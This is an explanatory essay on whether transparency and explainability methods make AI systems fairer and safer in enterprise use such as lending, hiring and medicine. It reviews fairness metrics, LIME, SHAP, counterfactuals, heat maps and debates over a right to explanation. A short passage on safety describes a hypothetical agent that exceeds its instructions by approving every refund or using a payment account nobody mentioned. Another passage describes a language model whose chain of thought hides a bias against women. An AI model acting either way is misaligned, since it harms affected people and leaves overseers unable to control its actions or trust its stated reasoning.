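# Whether transparency and explainability make AI systems fairer and safer in enterprise use

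## What transparency, explanation, bias and safety mean here

Transparency and explainability cover several ways of showing people how an artificial intelligence (AI) system works or why it produced a particular result. Companies, regulators and researchers often recommend them to make decisions fairer and safer, especially in enterprise deployment, where an organisation uses AI in its own work to screen job applicants, decide on loans, support diagnoses or run software agents. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) warns that AI screening tools can turn away qualified applicants "for reasons no one—including the employer—can adequately explain". Burrows formerly chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces the law against discrimination at work.

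Making a model transparent can mean several things, which serve different readers, and a company can do any one of them without the rest. Suppose a lender uses a model to decide on personal loans and ends up approving 60% of the men who apply and 40% of the women. The lender could publish those two percentages, tell each refused applicant what counted against them, or replace the model with a points table that fits on one page. If the lender uses an AI that writes out its reasoning, staff could keep that text and read it. A research team could also study the numbers inside the system.

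A trained model is a program whose rule comes from data. Engineers start with a formula full of adjustable numbers, then run a procedure that changes the numbers until the formula's outputs closely fit the known outcomes of past cases. For the lender, the past cases are old loans and the output is an estimate of the chance that an applicant will repay. The procedure, rather than a programmer, sets how much a high income raises that estimate or a missed payment lowers it. Everyone whose estimate is above a cut-off gets the loan. A small model may have a dozen adjustable numbers, which a person can read, but a neural network can have billions, and reading them one by one would reveal almost nothing.

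A language model is a neural network that engineers train on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to follow instructions. Because it reads and writes text, the same model can summarise a loan file or rank job applications. When a company connects it to email, databases and other software, it can also work as an agent, carrying out a task in many steps with little supervision.

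The provider builds the system, the deployer uses it in its own work, and the affected person is the one the system's decisions concern. When a bank buys a credit score from a vendor, the vendor is the provider, the bank is the deployer, and the applicant is the affected person. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors about how US lenders check their models for discrimination. They note that the rules bind institutions that provide credit directly but not the vendors of credit scores. The company that has to answer for a refusal may therefore know little about how the score was produced. Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, also count regulators and users as interested parties, and they ask anyone who praises an explanation to specify which party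 it benefits.

### Five kinds of transparency

Researchers disagree on terminology. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) observes that many conflate "interpretability" with "explainability". *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) treats the study of a network's internal workings as a branch of after-the-fact explanation, while *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) treats it as a separate field. It is safer to sort the methods by what each one lets a person see.

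Disclosure is information that a provider or deployer publishes about a system as a whole, such as the data behind it, its test results, its known limits and the incidents it has caused. Its readers may include corporate buyers, regulators and journalists. The lender's two approval rates would be a revealing disclosure, but a woman who read them would learn nothing about why she was refused. A disclosure also contains only what the company measured and was willing to publish. Some writers define transparency much more strictly. *Tracing the Data Trail* calls a language-model system transparent only if the model's parameters are public and users can also observe the filters and tools around it.

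A post-hoc explanation is an account of one output that a separate method produces afterwards. A common form is feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its contribution to the output. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, ran a loan experiment in which some participants saw an applicant's profile with a coloured bar beside each feature. The bar was blue if the feature pushed the model towards predicting on-time repayment and red if it pushed towards late repayment. Other post-hoc methods find a counterfactual, which is a small change that would have reversed the result, or past cases similar to the present one. These explanations can be of some use to loan officers, applicants and engineers. However, each chart covers only one applicant, so a woman's chart doesn't show how she compares with male applicants.

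An explanation made outside the model may describe the model incorrectly. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the output, and whether attributions are faithful depends on how the method computes them. The glossary in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) distinguishes faithfulness from completeness, which means including enough detail about the original model's variables and values for a reader to understand what the model is doing. An explanation could correctly identify the main reason for a refusal but lack the detail someone needs to act on it.

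A person can read the whole rule an inherently interpretable model uses, so there is no need for a separate explanation that might be wrong. The lender's model might start every applicant at 300 points, add 5 for each year in the current job, subtract 40 for each missed payment, and approve anyone who reaches 320. Linear models, which multiply each input by a fixed weight and add up the results, are the usual example. A readable rule doesn't have to be public, and the lender could show the points table only to its auditors. Reading the rule also doesn't settle whether it is fair. For example, women who took time out to raise children might have fewer years in their current job, which the table wouldn't show.

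A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) lists it among the techniques for producing explanations. It is by far the easiest of these to read because it is written in ordinary sentences. The provider decides whether to show the full text, a summary or nothing. The text may leave out factors that influenced the answer. An unverbalised bias is a factor that systematically shifts a model's decisions but is not cited in its chain of thought. If a language model marked down women's loan applications while its chain of thought discussed only income and debts, a careful reader of any single case would find nothing wrong.

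Internal inspection examines a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, and the components that compute them, rather than the text it produces. Much of this work is called mechanistic interpretability. A researcher might find a pattern of activations that appears for female applicants, switch it off, and check whether the approvals change. That takes specialist training and access to the model's internals, which the provider has but a deployer who rents the model over the internet usually lacks. Applicants would see none of this unless someone translated the findings for them. Researchers also can't yet decode everything inside a model, and *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* cautions that transparency methods often scale poorly to modern generative models and so to the agents that companies build on them.

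### Bias and how to measure it

"Bias" has two meanings. In the factual sense, a model is biased when some factor systematically shifts its decisions in one direction. Income does this in every lending model, and few people object. In the other sense, the shift is unfair because it disadvantages people for something that should not count against them. Counting and testing can establish the shift, but calling it unfair also requires a judgement about which factors may count, which is partly a matter of law. US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means deciding by a protected trait such as race or sex, from disparate impact, where a practice that looks neutral produces worse results for one group and the business cannot justify it. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues report in *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination* that creditworthiness is the only justification courts have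 accepted in lending.

Deck and colleagues distinguish people's sense of whether a decision was fair from the formal criteria, because the two can differ. Researchers also have to measure them differently, using psychological scales for people's perceptions and statistics for the formal criteria. An explanation might therefore make a process feel fairer without changing any decisions.

The simplest formal measure is the parity ratio, the approval rate of the disadvantaged group divided by that of the advantaged group. The lender approves 40% of women and 60% of men, so its ratio is 0.67. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb for hiring, enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). To reach a ratio of 0.80 without changing anything for men, the lender would have to approve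 48% of women. Lenders have no fixed threshold, but many flag ratios below 0.80 or 0.90, according to the finance newsletter Open Banker. Because the measure is a ratio, a wide gap in approval rates can pass the 0.80 threshold while a narrow one fails. Rates of 90% and 75% give a ratio of 0.83, while rates of 10% and 7% give 0.70.

The four-fifths rule's legal standing is changing. On 8 December 2026 the EEOC rescinded its nearly 50-year-old guidelines on hiring and promotion, as the Associated Press reported in WGAU's *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement* (2026). The rule was rescinded with them, according to the trade site TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* (2026). While the change was pending, the National Law Review cited the EEOC's statement that it would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines. An agency vote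 also cannot repeal the ban on disparate impact in employment, which is in the Civil Rights Act itself. In lending, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from its main credit regulation, effective 21 July 2026. It is unclear whether courts will accept this, according to Greenberg Traurig's legal memo *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). Black and colleagues note that courts have so far consistently read the underlying statute as forbidding disparate impact. The ratio is still a quick way to find a gap.

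A group's low approval rate may reflect real differences in creditworthiness, so Coots and colleagues compared profits instead. They reasoned that a lender who prices risk correctly should earn about the same on every group. On about 79,000 loans from one online platform, the lender earned 9.1% a year from women and 8.3% from men. They traced the difference to a model that overestimated women's risk. US lenders are not allowed to collect borrowers' gender or race, so the platform estimated gender from first names, and race from surnames and addresses.

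Equal error rates are a stricter standard than equal approval. A model meets this standard when its false negative and false positive rates are both the same for men and women. The false negative rate is the share of applicants who would have repaid that the lender refused, and the false positive rate is the share of applicants who would not have repaid that it approved. Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2025) argue that fair-lending practice has focused too narrowly on equal outcomes, and that unequal accuracy in identifying creditworthy applicants also seriously damages access to credit. The standard is difficult to apply in practice because a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

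These measures can conflict when groups differ in their base rates, here the share of applicants who would repay. If 500 of 800 men and 300 of 800 women would repay, a lender that approves 90% of those who would repay and 10% of those who would not in each group has equal error rates, but it approves 60% of the men and 40% of the women.

In a paired test, the tester submits two applications that are identical except for one trait and compares the results, rather than comparing group totals. In the best-known version, which Goyal and colleagues cite, an applicant with a "White-sounding" name was more likely to get a call back than one with an "African-American-sounding" name and the same résumé. The test is based on individual fairness, the principle that similar people should get similar treatment. Like the parity ratio and the error rates, it is an outcome test, which checks what a system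 decides but not why.

Testing a model by changing a single trait will miss much of its bias if other inputs, called proxies, carry the same information. Goyal and colleagues give zip code as a proxy for race, length of credit history for age, and university for gender, since some colleges admit only women. A model that ignores gender can still fail the parity test if its inputs include proxies. Many interviewees told Black and colleagues that their lending firms look for proxies by reviewing a model's inputs one by one, first asking whether each has an intuitive connection with creditworthiness and then testing statistically whether it correlates strongly with a protected trait.

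### Safety in enterprise use

For a company that uses AI in its daily work, safety covers more ordinary failures than the catastrophes discussed in much AI writing. The most obvious is a wrong decision that harms someone, such as a missed tumour or a loan refused to a person who would have repaid it. Safety overlaps with bias but is distinct from it. A diagnostic model that misses one in five tumours in both men and women is dangerous even though its error rate for people who are ill is the same for both sexes.

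Some models get the right answers by relying on patterns that will not hold under new conditions. Training reinforces any pattern that fits the past cases, including accidental ones. A model for reading chest X-rays might rely on a mark that one hospital's scanner prints on images from its intensive care ward. It would score well in that hospital's tests and fail at a hospital whose scanner prints no such mark. A lending model trained only on years of low unemployment could similarly go wrong in a recession, and its earlier results would not have revealed the problem.

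Agents add the risk of exceeding instructions. A company might ask an agent to clear a backlog of refund requests and find that it approved them all, or that it used a payment account nobody mentioned in the task. Each step may look reasonable by itself. The harm comes from the agent's actions, which the final output may not show. Some of that harm, such as a payment sent or a record deleted, will have happened before anyone reads an explanation.

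## The argument that explanation makes AI fairer and safer

People who recommend explaining AI systems usually leave out the steps between the explanation and the benefit. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. The explanation reports what produced the output.
2. If the system has a bias or a fault, what the explanation reports would show it.
3. The person who sees the explanation recognises the bias or fault and decides better.
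4. The organisation then corrects the system, or someone forces it to.

All four could hold for the chest X-ray model that relies on a mark from one hospital's scanner. Suppose radiologists see each result alongside a heat map, a copy of the image coloured to show the areas that most influenced the result. The map is brightest over the printed mark in the corner, where there is no lung. A radiologist notices this, disregards the result and reports the problem. The hospital then stops using the model until the provider has retrained it.

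The lender's model could fail at any of these steps. It might refuse a woman a loan mainly because she has spent only a year in her current job, after taking time out to raise children. The explanation might wrongly give her income as the main reason, or it might correctly give her time in the job without showing that this input lowers approvals for women in general. A loan officer who saw the same reason on many women's files might think it sensible. If the officer did object, the lender might keep the model anyway because it was profitable.

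Each step depends on the ones before it, so the losses compound. If each of the four steps worked 80% of the time, a hypothetical figure, explanations would lead to the correction of about 41 faults in every 100 (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). Good evidence for one premise therefore can't make up for weak evidence for another. Explanations can still do some good when the last step fails. A radiologist who disregards a bad result helps that patient even if the hospital never fixes the model.

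### Necessary, sufficient or merely helpful

Writers also differ in how much they claim. Some hold that no AI system can be fair or safe without explanation. Leslie (2019), in *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety*, a guide for the public sector from the Alan Turing Institute, calls understanding the logic of AI systems "a precondition for ensuring their safety and fairness". Baker and Xiang (2023), in *Explainable AI is Responsible AI*, extend the claim to robustness, privacy, transparency and accountability, and conclude that "[explainable AI] is an essential foundation for every pillar of [responsible AI]".

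Other writers treat explanation as sufficient for fairness. Deck and colleagues quote a 2020 survey by Barredo Arrieta and others that describes explainability as a capacity to "guarantee fairness". The most cautious writers say only that explanation may help.

Deck and colleagues give a counterexample to each of two claims, that explainability is always necessary for fairness and that it is always sufficient. A lender can show that its model has equal error rates for men and women by counting outcomes, without knowing how the model works. And a readable model may still be unfair, like the points table that penalises career breaks.

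Baker and Xiang review studies in which explanation methods helped researchers assess fairness, robustness or safety. These studies can show that explanation is useful, but they don't support the stronger claim that it is essential, because they don't rule out other ways of finding the same faults.

The claim that explanation helps is harder both to refute and to establish. It depends on how often the four premises hold, and on whether an organisation would do better to spend the same money and staff time on something else, such as an outcome test.

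### Seven claims about fairness

Deck and colleagues reviewed what researchers say explanation does for fairness. In September 2022, they searched for articles published since 2016 and found 1,003 records. They narrowed these to 122 relevant articles, then followed citations to and from these articles until they had 175. They extracted the claims each article made, noted what evidence it gave, and grouped the claims into seven types. The table pairs each type with one of the main objections Deck and colleagues raise.

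| Claimed benefit of explanation | Objection |
|---|---|
| It makes AI fairer in a general sense | The claim leaves open which kind of fairness, for whom, and how |
| It lets people report whether a model meets formal fairness criteria | A model can give sex no weight and still approve fewer women, through proxies |
| It lets people find the sources of unfairness | The methods build in disputed assumptions about what counts as discrimination |
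| It helps people reduce unfairness | Removing a protected trait can leave proxies in place or make predictions worse for a minority |
| It informs people's judgement of whether a system is fair | Whoever produces the explanation can choose one that hides the problem |
| It makes people see a system as fairer | People may come to trust an unfair system |
| It lets people apply their own ideas of fairness | Common explanations don't show the unequal results that people would need to correct |

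Many of the articles treat a low weight on a protected trait as a sign of fairness. Deck and colleagues reply that a low weight is neither necessary nor sufficient for equal approval rates. A model that gives sex little weight can still approve men and women at different rates if it relies on proxies, which are other inputs that correlate with sex. Groups can also differ in their base rates. If a smaller share of female than male applicants would repay, a lender that wanted equal approval rates might have to take sex into account.

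Ignoring the trait can also make a model less accurate for the people this is meant to protect. Students from richer families can pay for coaching and retake a college admissions test, so the same score may indicate different ability in different groups. A model that includes group membership as an input can adjust for this. If an engineer saw that input in an explanation and deleted it, the model could no longer make the adjustment.

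Who produces the explanation can affect whether organisations correct their systems at all. Deck and colleagues cite an experiment by John-Mathews on the "denunciatory power" of explanations, meaning their capacity to reveal unfair incidents. He found that providers have an incentive to choose the explanation least able to reveal such incidents, because it draws the fewest complaints.

Deck and colleagues find the literature highly optimistic overall. They criticize many of its claims as vague, unrealistic about what the methods can deliver, or missing an explanation of why the kind of fairness in question matters. Their survey assesses what researchers have written and does not measure the effects of explanations, so a claim they consider vague can still be true. Their search also predates the release of ChatGPT, which makes the survey a poor guide to the written reasoning of language models.

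Official guidance also links explanation with fairness. Pi (2023) notes in *Beyond XAI* that of 28 sets of AI principles that address explainability, 26 also explicitly discuss fairness. Discussing both in one document doesn't establish that explanation leads to fairness.

### Reasons for the person affected

One argument for explanation would hold even if explanations never improved a system's accuracy or closed a gap between groups. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) argues that powerful institutions owe people reasons because people need those reasons to look after their own interests. Vredenburgh calls this informed self-advocacy, which covers having a say in the rules, planning one's life around them, and contesting mistaken or unfair decisions. Josef K., the hero of Kafka's *The Trial*, can do none of these. Officials arrest and eventually execute him without telling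 him the charge, so he can't appeal, and he couldn't have avoided punishment by obeying the rules.

Vredenburgh sees something similar in Washington, D.C., which in 2009 introduced a model called IMPACT to identify poorly performing teachers. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs could not find anyone to explain why. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how anyone could justify judging people by a measure they could not explain. Her objection would stand even if the model had correctly identified the worst teachers.

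On this account, a protection counts as a right only if it serves a weighty and widespread interest that is under threat, serves it better than the alternatives, and imposes a tolerable burden. Vredenburgh applies the right to explanation only to hierarchical institutions that people can't realistically avoid, such as welfare agencies and many employers and lenders.

Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to argue that unfairness is hard to detect without an explanation, so evidence of unfairness can't easily replace one. Behm applied for a series of low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and complained to the EEOC. Most applicants don't have a lawyer in the family, and without knowing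 why an employer thinks a test score matters, they can't easily tell whether its use is objectionable.

The cost of providing useful explanations is a harder problem. Most people wouldn't understand a detailed explanation of a complex model, a simple one might leave out information they need, and tailoring one to each person would be expensive. Vredenburgh proposes that institutions describe their rules in general terms, explain the reasons for them, and provide free access to experts who help people use this information, much as caseworkers do in welfare offices.

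Australia's automated welfare-debt scheme shows how useful a general description of an algorithm can be. The algorithm spread people's yearly income evenly across the year. If a fruit picker earned A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, and earned nothing and claimed benefits in the other 13, the algorithm would credit her with A$1,000 in every fortnight and calculate that she owed money back. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct such mistakes without knowing how the agency had handled their own file. The case is stronger evidence for telling people the general rule than for explaining each output separately.

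In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) doubt that people have such a right in most cases. They argue that the most plausible versions of the right are superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to secure what people care about. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but think such cases are too rare to support a right. For example, an employer could check whether a personality test screens out people with bipolar disorder without explaining anything to Behm. Pi also reports the criticism that contesting decisions puts the burden on the people the decisions have harmed. But testing a system from outside helps only if somebody does it, and Behm's complaint began with a single applicant's score.

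Vredenburgh concedes that someone refused a benefit can't use an explanation to overturn the refusal if there is no appeals process. The explanation also has to be true. If the lender wrongly told the woman with one year in her job that her income was too low, she might move to a better-paid job. That would reset her time in the job to zero and weaken her next application.

### Proof that it works, without knowing why

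The main objection to requiring explanations comes from medicine. *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (Holm, 2023) calls it the Validation View, which holds that a clinician may rely on a model's output without an explanation if the model has passed the safety and reliability tests that regulators use for drugs and devices.

The philosopher Alex John London, whom Holm cites, defends this position with examples from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before they understood how it relieved pain. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century and are still not certain why it works.

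Meanwhile, some treatments that came with convincing explanations did harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return, and only clinical trials showed the theory was false. In a trial of people at high risk of lung cancer, those who took high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A developed more cancer and died at a higher rate than those who didn't.

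London concludes that patients will suffer if hospitals prefer a less accurate model merely because they can explain it. He proposes that regulators limit each model to the tasks on which tests have shown it to be accurate. Developers would test it on data from varied settings and compare it with ordinary care in prospective trials, and hospitals would keep checking it afterwards.

The history of radical mastectomy shows that a plausible theory can't replace a trial. It has less bearing on whether to look inside a model, because "explanation" means something different in each case. The theory behind the surgery was about how cancer spreads in the body, while a heat map is about which parts of an image affected a program's output. People can see that a model shouldn't rely on a scanner's mark without having a theory of lung disease.

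*Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) examines post-hoc explanations of models. Many of these come from a second, simpler model that engineers fit to the first model's predictions, and which can only approximate the original. Babic and colleagues warn of "ersatz understanding", in which a doctor believes she knows why the model reached its result but has seen only a rationale that may have nothing to do with the cause. They add that changing a few pixels in an image can produce a very different explanation. Requiring explanations could also keep the most accurate models off the market in fields such as image recognition, where simple approximations fit badly.

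An approximation can be wrong in some places and still be right about the scanner mark, so the point about imperfect copies is weaker than it may seem. How often such explanations are wrong, and whether anyone can tell when, are empirical questions.

Babic and colleagues want regulators to ask for well-designed clinical trials instead of explanations, at least for some higher-risk devices. But they also report that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared most medical AI devices through a route that requires only substantial equivalence to a device already on the market, usually without a trial. A hospital that went without explanations because it trusted validation might therefore have had neither explanations nor validation.

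They also make an exception. If a model used predicted kidney damage to decide which patients get dialysis when machines are limited, they would want an inherently interpretable model, even if it were somewhat less accurate, because patients are entitled to know in advance how the hospital will choose between them. A later review of the medical debate, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, finds a compelling case against black boxes that make decisions autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks an explanation.

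### Whether humans explain themselves any better

A different objection is that critics ask more of machines than of people. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, point out that people often misjudge their own motives and make up reasons afterwards. They quote a researcher who says that a human credit checker is more likely to lend to a well-groomed young applicant than to an unshaven one, which no refusal letter would mention. They support a right to explanation, but they think it should require a few sentences on the main considerations, as a good human decision-maker would give, rather than an account of the machine's internal workings.

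In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill accepts for the sake of argument that AI can be as transparent as a person, but argues that this may not be enough, because how much people need to see depends on how dangerous the hidden part is. Human prejudice is familiar and fairly predictable, whereas a model may discriminate in ways nobody has thought to look for. For instance, a lending model might disadvantage night-shift workers by marking down people who apply at three in the morning.

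Hill probably overstates how uniform people are, since two loan officers in the same branch may have quite different prejudices. A model that one lender uses everywhere will treat the same application alike in every branch, so a fault in it reaches far more applicants than one officer's prejudice does. The model is also much easier to test than a loan officer, because a tester can run 10,000 paired tests on it overnight. These differences are a good reason to demand more of machines than of people, but they most clearly justify demanding outcome tests.

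### Where a good average falls short

Good test results may not hold when conditions change, as with the X-ray model at a hospital whose scanner prints no mark. London's tests in varied settings would catch that fault. His continued checks after deployment might catch later faults, but they need the correct answers, which can take a long time to arrive. A lender may wait years to learn whether its borrowers have repaid, and a recession may begin and end in that time. If an explanation showed that the lender's model relied heavily on a figure likely to shift in a recession, the lender could investigate before the losses began.

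According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, the computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi wants auditors to use explanations to find a model's flaws, but warns that advice that seems transparent can make people who receive it overconfident. Auditors have other tools too, so the claim is only that explanation helps them, not that it is necessary.

A system's average accuracy also doesn't explain its recommendation for a particular person. Holm discusses an example in which an AI system ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer, recommends removing both breasts and lists the likely side effects. Her doctor can tell her that the system is usually right, but not why it ranks this operation above the alternatives. Doctors are supposed to make such decisions with the patient, taking into account what matters to her, and Holm argues that a track record isn't enough for that.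 He limits the argument to shared decisions and accepts that validation alone may justify a clinician in relying on the system in other cases.

The argument also assumes that somebody can give her a genuine explanation, which Babic and colleagues doubt. Holm replies that science routinely explains things with simplified models. The ideal gas law, for example, falsely treats molecules as points that don't attract one another, yet it helps people understand how real gases behave. But physicists know that the law is inaccurate at high pressures and low temperatures. A doctor who reads a post-hoc explanation of one patient's result would likewise need to know when the method that produced the explanation is unreliable.

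## Whether feature explanations report what the model did

The argument for explanation depends on the premise that an explanation reports what produced the output. Companies mostly use LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations for loan files, job applications and similar records. These methods calculate different things, so an explanation that correctly answers one question can mislead a reader who takes it as the answer to another.

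### Fitting a simple model around one case

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) needs no access to a model's inner workings. Suppose the lender's model rejects a woman's loan application. LIME makes several thousand altered copies of the application, runs them through the model and records the scores. It then fits a linear model with only a few inputs to these scores, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. The linear model's weights are the explanation. They might show that, for applications like hers, each missed payment lowers the score by 0.20 and each extra year in the job raises it by 0.05.

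Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME and used it to examine a classifier they had trained to tell online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The classifier got 94% of the test posts right, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Like the X-ray model that relied on a scanner's mark, the classifier would fail on data from other sources.

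A linear model can't fit every pattern, though. If the lender's model marked down both very small and very large loans, a straight line fitted around a medium-sized loan would be almost flat, and the explanation would suggest that loan size doesn't matter. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation when a model is highly non-linear even close to the case being explained. They suggest measuring how well the linear model matches the original on the altered copies, and showing users the result. The choice of terms also limits what LIME can explain. For images, the terms are patches, which can't explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the tone covers the whole image.

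### Dividing up a score

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players according to what each contributes. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used it to build SHAP, which treats a model's inputs as the players. The winnings are the difference between the model's average score and its score for one applicant. The formula is:

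φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the credit given to input i, n is the number of inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in a set S, and v(S) is the model's score when it has only the inputs in S. The sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The result is the same as adding the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging how much the score changes when i is added.

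Suppose the lender's model uses only income and time in the job. With neither input, it scores an applicant at 0.50. With income alone the score is 0.70, with time in the job alone it is 0.60, and with both it is 0.90. There are two possible orders, and each has a weight of one half:

- Income raises the score by 0.20 if it comes first (0.50 to 0.70) and by 0.30 if it comes second (0.60 to 0.90), so it gets 0.25.
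- Time in the job raises the score by 0.10 if it comes first (0.50 to 0.60) and by 0.20 if it comes second (0.70 to 0.90), so it gets 0.15.

The two credits add up to 0.40, the whole difference between 0.50 and 0.90. Together the inputs add 0.10 more than the sum of what each adds alone, and the formula splits this extra 0.10 equally between them.

Lundberg and Lee showed that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions. The credits must add up to the model's output, an absent input must get no credit, and an input must not lose credit when a change to the model makes it contribute more. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) gives the full proof. Shapley values are hard to calculate exactly because a model with 30 inputs has more than a billion sets of inputs. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that exact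 calculation is intractable in general, so software usually estimates the values from a sample of the sets. The exception is models built from decision trees, which are common in lending. A version called TreeSHAP can calculate their values exactly and quickly.

### How to leave an input out

The theorem doesn't specify how to calculate the scores v(S). Most models can't run without a value for income, so the software fills in other people's incomes and averages the resulting scores. The interventional method draws these people from the whole dataset, while the conditional method draws only from people who match the applicant on the inputs the model still has. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by the conditional method, then proposed simplifying the calculation by assuming that the inputs are independent, which turns it into the interventional method.

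According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the two methods agree only when the inputs really are independent. An extreme case shows how far apart they can be. Suppose a model has two inputs, A and B, and its score is simply A. Half of all applicants have A = 1 and the rest have A = 0, and B is always a perfect copy of A. For an applicant with A = 1, the calculation looks like this:

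| | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Score with neither input | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Score with A only | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Score with B only | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Score with both | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Credit to A | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Credit to B | 0 | 0.25 |

The columns differ only in the row for B alone. The interventional method averages over everyone, ignoring the information B gives about A. The conditional method averages only over people with B = 1, all of whom also have A = 1. As a result, B gets no credit under the interventional method and half the credit under the conditional method, even though the model is the same.

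Now suppose A is the applicant's college, B is gender, and the lender's applicants all come from one men's college and one women's college. The model approves every man and refuses every woman. An interventional explanation gives gender a score of zero, which is accurate in that the model never uses it, but a reader could easily conclude that the model treats men and women alike. A conditional explanation gives gender half the credit, which reveals the connection but could lead the reader to think the model uses gender directly. If the lender doesn't record gender, neither explanation will include it.

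*Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026) describes the interventional method as roughly "true to the model" and the conditional one as "true to the data". However, the interventional method scores people who couldn't exist, such as a man at the women's college or a 20-year-old with 25 years in the same job. A model's response to them may be arbitrary because its training data included no one like them. The conditional method can give a lot of credit to an input the model doesn't use, as it did with B.

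One proposed compromise restricts the interventional calculation to realistic combinations of inputs. Another, in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026), relies on a diagram of which inputs cause which others, so somebody has to know the causes first. A company that reports "the SHAP values" without naming the method omits a choice that can change the result.

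### What would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation tells a person what would have changed the decision, without dividing credit among the features. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a lender telling an applicant that it refused her because her income was £30,000 and would have approved her at £45,000. They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better result next time, and they argue that none of these requires explaining the model's internal logic.

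The lender can check such a statement by changing the income on the application and running the model again. If the model approves the altered application, the statement is true of the model. It is harder to show that an attribution is true of the model.

A true counterfactual explanation may still be only one of many. On the lender's points table, an applicant with six years in the job and one missed payment gets 290 points, 30 short of the 320 he needs. The lender could truthfully tell him that he would have got the loan without the missed payment, or with 12 years in the job. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several counterfactuals, chosen partly by what they can realistically change.

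A counterfactual also holds every other input constant, which people often can't do. For example, moving to a better-paid job resets their time in the job. Wachter and colleagues suggest calculating such changes together, but their method doesn't require knowing how one fact about a person affects another. A counterfactual can therefore describe the model accurately and still be poor advice.

### Early tests of heat maps

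The usual attribution for images is a heat map, like the one that exposed the scanner's mark on the chest X-ray. A map can look convincing whether or not it is faithful. To test faithfulness, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, took a neural network that recognised objects in photographs and replaced its learned numbers with random ones, layer by layer. A faithful map should change as the network loses what it has learned. The maps from two methods, Gradients and GradCAM, did change, but those from Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM stayed the same even after every layer had been randomised.

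Another test used networks trained on images with shuffled labels, so they could only memorize which random label went with which image. Guided BackProp still highlighted most of each handwritten digit, as if the digit's shape had determined the answer. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained model. A map that neatly outlines a lung could therefore impress a radiologist without revealing anything about the model.

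*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the result depended partly on the choice of images. It used pictures containing more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, and models trained to respond to only one of them. Guided BackProp highlighted the right object and passed. The 2018 experiments remain good evidence that people can't judge a map by its appearance, but they are weaker evidence against any particular method.

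A common test for data in tables removes the inputs that an explanation ranks highest, retrains the model and measures the drop in accuracy. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* uses this test on models that track what students have learned. The test can mislead when inputs overlap. If an engineer removed A from the earlier example and retrained, the new model would use B and be just as accurate, so the test would suggest that A had never mattered.

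### When methods disagree

If most explanation methods were faithful in the same sense, they would usually agree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies, and 21 said they had often seen methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One recalled a loan refusal where a past bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

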